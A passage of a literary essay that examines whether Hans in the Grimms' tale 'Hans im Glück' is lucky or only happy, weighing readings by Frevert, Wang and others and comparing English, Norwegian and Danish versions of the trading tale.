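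A person can also be lucky without being happy. The essay *Aus »Hans im Glück« lernen?* ("Learning from 'Hans in Luck'?") compares Hans with the novelist Albert Camus, who learned in October 1957 that he had won the Nobel Prize. The next day Camus wrote in his diary that he felt dejected, and that he had known true fame at twenty, when he was poor. He added, "My mother." Hans, who is running home to his own mother with nothing, seems to be the opposite case. Germans use his name in that sense. *Märchen*, a dissertation on fairy tales and upbringing (Feyen-Mülhausen, 2011), explains that a "Hans im Glück" is someone who isn't much good at business, or perhaps at life, but stays contented anyway.

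The Grimms' telling also separates the two senses. Fairy-tale narrators usually announce at the end that the hero is happy, but Frevert, citing an essay by Marion Schmaus on the Grimms' seekers of happiness, observes that Hans acts as his own narrator. This is truer of his luck than of his happiness. The narrator tells us that Hans's eyes shine and that he runs home with a light heart, so we have good reason to believe he is happy. But only Hans and the grinder say that he has done well out of the day.

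### A fool, a shopper or a sage

In a 1987 book on the Grimms' tales, which Frevert quotes, the literary scholar Maria Tatar calls Hans an "archetypical fool". The story gives her plenty of support. Hans can neither ride nor milk, he believes every stranger, and he can list his trades for the grinder, all the way back to the gold, without noticing that he keeps ending up with less. But his foolishness mostly counts against his claim to be lucky, since he can be badly wrong about what a goose is worth and still be right that he feels wonderful.

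Frevert sees Hans as a man between two periods, who belongs partly to an older "moral economy" in which duties to God and family matter as well as possessions. According to a German encyclopedia of 1788, luck came from God's providence, so people could only pray, work and trust. Hans has worked faithfully for seven years, trusts everyone, and thanks God on his knees.

Hans also seems modern to Frevert, because he decides for himself what happiness is and pursues it. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, defined felicity as "continuall successe" in getting the things one desires from time to time. Frevert thinks Hans acts on this definition, although he prospers only in his imagination. She suggests that he might be the prototype of the modern consumer, who is always shopping for the next happy experience. The comparison fits the trade for the grindstone, which the grinder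 sells him with what amounts to an advertisement for a carefree life. It fits less well when Hans gives up the pig, since he was satisfied with it until the lad frightened him.

In Frevert's account, Immanuel Kant represents the opposite view. He wrote in 1784 that human beings were not made to live like contented shepherds in Arcadia, because their nature drives them into rivalry, labour and trouble, which develop their abilities. He thought they should try to become worthy of happiness, whether or not they get it. Frevert remarks that Hans is trying to escape work and conflict, at least for a while. Still, Hans doesn't do badly by Kant's standard, since he has just finished seven years of honest service and deceives nobody that day. He may well deserve to be happy, even if he is mistaken about what has happened to him.

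Wang gives the most admiring reading, seeing Hans as a sage of Daoism, the Chinese philosophy of living in accord with the *Dao*, or "way". Wang compares him to an old man in a Chinese story whose horse runs away. The neighbours pity him, and he asks how they know it is a misfortune. The horse comes back with several fine horses, the neighbours congratulate him, and he asks how they know it is good luck. Then his son breaks both legs while riding, and the old man asks his question again. Soon afterwards, nine-tenths of the young men who defend the fort die in an invasion, but the son survives because he is unfit to fight.

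Wang argues that Hans, like the old man, doesn't accept other people's ideas of gain and loss. Hans measures his happiness by how close he is to home, and in this reading his mother and home stand for the *Dao*. The *Dao De Jing*, the founding text of Daoism, teaches that a person reaches the *Dao* by lessening and lessening again, and Hans's possessions shrink until he has none.

It's a lovely comparison, but the two men react to events in opposite ways. The old man refuses to call anything good or bad luck until he has seen what comes of it. Hans calls nearly everything wonderful luck on the spot, and he jumps and weeps for joy. The idea of lessening doesn't quite fit Hans either, because two stones are harder to carry than a goose, and after the last trade he creeps along like a snail and has to stop every minute.

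Wang also cites a film of the tale by Rolf Losansky and Gabriel Genschow that follows the gold after Hans gives it up. Two robbers threaten to kill the rider for it. Then they can't find anywhere safe to sleep and quarrel over the gold, and it falls into the water. The film-makers invented these events, which make Hans seem lucky to have lost the gold. In the Grimms' story, the rider leaves with a fortune.

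### Letting go of the stones

Hans never decides to give anything up, though many readers admire him for freeing himself from possessions and the narrator says that he ends the day "free from every burden". He wants the horse, the cow, the pig and the grindstone, and he takes the goose to stay out of prison. He loses the stones by accident. Frevert mentions the Franciscan monks, who chose poverty and were highly respected for it. Hans can't claim that kind of credit, since he was trying to get richer.

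Wang replies to this with a story about Yao, a legendary Chinese ruler. A border guard wishes Yao wealth, long life and many sons. Yao declines all three, because sons bring worries, wealth brings trouble and long life brings disappointment. The guard answers that Yao would have nothing to worry about if he gave each son an occupation and shared his wealth with others. Wang concludes that refusing riches on principle is as petty as chasing them, and that Hans is wiser than Yao because he takes what comes and lets it go.

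On this view, Hans's detachment shows in how he takes the loss, so it doesn't matter that he never chose to lose the grindstone. His joy when it falls into the well is good evidence that he is detached. At most a few hours earlier, he believed the stone would keep money in his pocket for the rest of his life. A man attached to that prospect would have despaired or tried to fish the stone out.

But Hans is also exhausted, hungry and suddenly rid of a heavy load. Anyone might jump for joy at that and regret it in the morning. The guard's advice to accept wealth and share it doesn't support Hans's case very well either, since he had a mother to share his with. Another of Wang's examples is a gardener who hauls water out of a well in his arms. When a visitor tells him about a device that could water a hundred ditches in a day, the gardener answers that he knows about such things and would be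 ashamed to use them, because people who work with machines end up with the heart of a machine. Unlike Hans, who accepts every trade without understanding what he loses, the gardener understands what he is turning down.

Hans's detachment is limited. He lets go of things easily once they are gone, which is a gift, but he wants new ones just as easily. If he had met a man with another animal at the well, he would probably have asked about it.

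### Contentment that fits any loss

A less flattering explanation is that Hans talks himself into being happy about his losses. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. *Explaining Social Behavior* (Elster, 2007) treats this as a general mechanism in which people come to prefer what they can get to what they can't. Von Weizsäcker's adaptive preferences are closely related. Suppose someone ranks four options A, B, C, D and then learns that A is unavailable. She may now rank them B, A, C, D. She would have had to settle for B anyway, but now she no longer pines for A.

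But people can also adapt too much. If her new ranking is C, B, A, D, she will choose C over B, which she used to like better. Elster adds that adapting may bring peace of mind but often involves a "self-poisoning of the mind" that could leave a person worse off overall. He means both sour grapes and "sweet lemons", where people persuade themselves that the poor thing they have is delicious.

Hans's behaviour fits this only in places. The fox belittles the grapes after failing to get them, but Hans complains about the gold while it is still on his shoulder, and he swears off riding while he still owns the horse. The goose is a better example of a sweet lemon. Hans takes her in a panic and only afterwards thinks it over and finds that he has gained by the trade. Similarly, at the well, he had only wished for a rest from carrying the stones *just then*, but when he loses them for good, he treats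 this as the answer to his prayers.

Even if Hans isn't fooling himself, his happiness is poor evidence that the trades were good for him. If he would have been just as happy to arrive with the gold or the goose, his joy reflects his temperament and can't show which outcome is best. He is cross in the ditch, frightened about the pig and miserable under the stones, but losing seven years' wages doesn't affect his mood. His mood is therefore a reliable sign of whether a load is hurting him, but not of whether he will have enough to live on next winter.

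None of this makes Hans's happiness fake or worthless. Now that the gold is gone, he is much better off cheerful than in tears. But he might adapt too well. If he decides that having nothing is best, he may not bother to ask his next master for wages.

### His mother and the men he met

Hans's mother also has a stake in the gold. Frevert points out that by the usual standards of 1800 his trades left him with no means of supporting himself or his aging mother, and no savings to start a household. The Grimms never say that she is old or poor, but she has been without her son for seven years, and the gold could have kept them both in comfort. He trades it away without asking her. Hans does think about her, since he imagines how pleased she will be with the goose, and this counts against Frevert's remark that he doesn't care about anyone's opinion, even his mother's.

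Frevert argues that Hans wants above all to get home quickly and embrace his mother, and that this will make them both happy. She adds that in an uncertain world it might even be rational to give up riches and rely on family. Hans is young and healthy, so he can earn money again while looking after his mother.

She is probably right about what matters most to him. But that doesn't justify the trades, because he never had to choose between the gold and his mother. He was already on his way to her with it, and a piece of it would have bought him a horse. The trades don't get him home quickly either, since the last one slows him down badly. And if a son has a duty to take care of his mother, as Frevert says, that duty is a reason to bring home his pay.

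Frevert writes that the trades served the greed of the men who tricked Hans. Wang thinks these men suffered for it in their own way, because the rider got a sore shoulder and the lad and the grinder traded away their consciences. But the Grimms show no sign that the lad or the grinder felt bad. If Hans's joy were enough to prove that he had done well, it would also prove that the grinder did him a favour by lying to sell him a worn stone. It makes more sense to say that the grinder cheated Hans and Hans doesn't mind.

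### Three other homecomings

The Grimms' tale ends before Hans's mother can speak, but the other tales in Ashliman's collection include the scene at home. In the English one, Mr. Vinegar's wife sends him to a fair with forty guineas to buy a cow, so that they can live on the butter and cheese. He buys an excellent cow, then swaps her for bagpipes because the piper is making money, the bagpipes for gloves because his fingers are cold, and the gloves for a stick because he is tired. Each time he thinks the new thing would make him the happiest man alive. His reasons are about as good as Hans's. But a parrot in a tree adds up his losses, laughs at him, and says he could have cut the stick from any hedge. He throws the stick at the bird and it lodges in the tree. He goes home with nothing, and his wife beats him.

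The Norwegian Gudbrand does no better at trading. He sets out to sell a cow, finds no buyer, and swaps her for a horse, then a pig, a goat, a sheep, a goose and a rooster. He sells the rooster for a shilling because he needs to eat. A neighbour expects Gudbrand's wife to be furious, and Gudbrand bets him a hundred dollars that she won't say a word against the trades. The neighbour listens at the door while she approves of every swap. She is thrilled about the goose, because she has longed for roast goose and wants down for her pillow. When she hears it is gone, she says she doesn't know how to cook a goose and can stuff the pillow with grass.

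Gudbrand's wife is a much purer case of Elster's mechanism than Hans is, since she changes her mind about each animal as soon as she learns that she can't have it. But at the end she says that what she really cares about is having Gudbrand safely back. Frevert imagines the same for Hans and his mother. It's easier for Gudbrand's wife to say, because the couple still have their farm, another cow and the hundred dollars he bet.

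Hans Christian Andersen's Danish version goes further and rewards the bad trades. An old peasant trades his horse for a cow, then a sheep, a goose, a chicken and finally a sack of rotten apples. He knows from the start that a horse is worth more than a cow, but says he doesn't care because a cow will be more useful to him. Two rich Englishmen bet him a heap of gold that his wife will scold him, but she kisses him. A mean neighbour had refused to lend her herbs that day, saying she couldn't lend even a shrivelled apple, and now the wife can offer her a sackful. The Englishmen gladly pay, saying it is worth the money to see a couple who are "always going down the hill, and yet always merry". Andersen's moral is that it pays when a wife insists that her husband knows best.

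All three men make the same kind of trades as Hans, but their homecomings differ because their wives want different things. Mrs. Vinegar needed the income from a cow. Gudbrand's wife and the old peasant's wife care more about their husbands than about livestock. Their kindness is worth having, but it doesn't make the swaps good bargains. Their husbands end up with money because they won bets, and they were lucky, in the ordinary English sense, to meet people who would make them. Hans meets nobody like that, so all he can hope for at home is a welcome.
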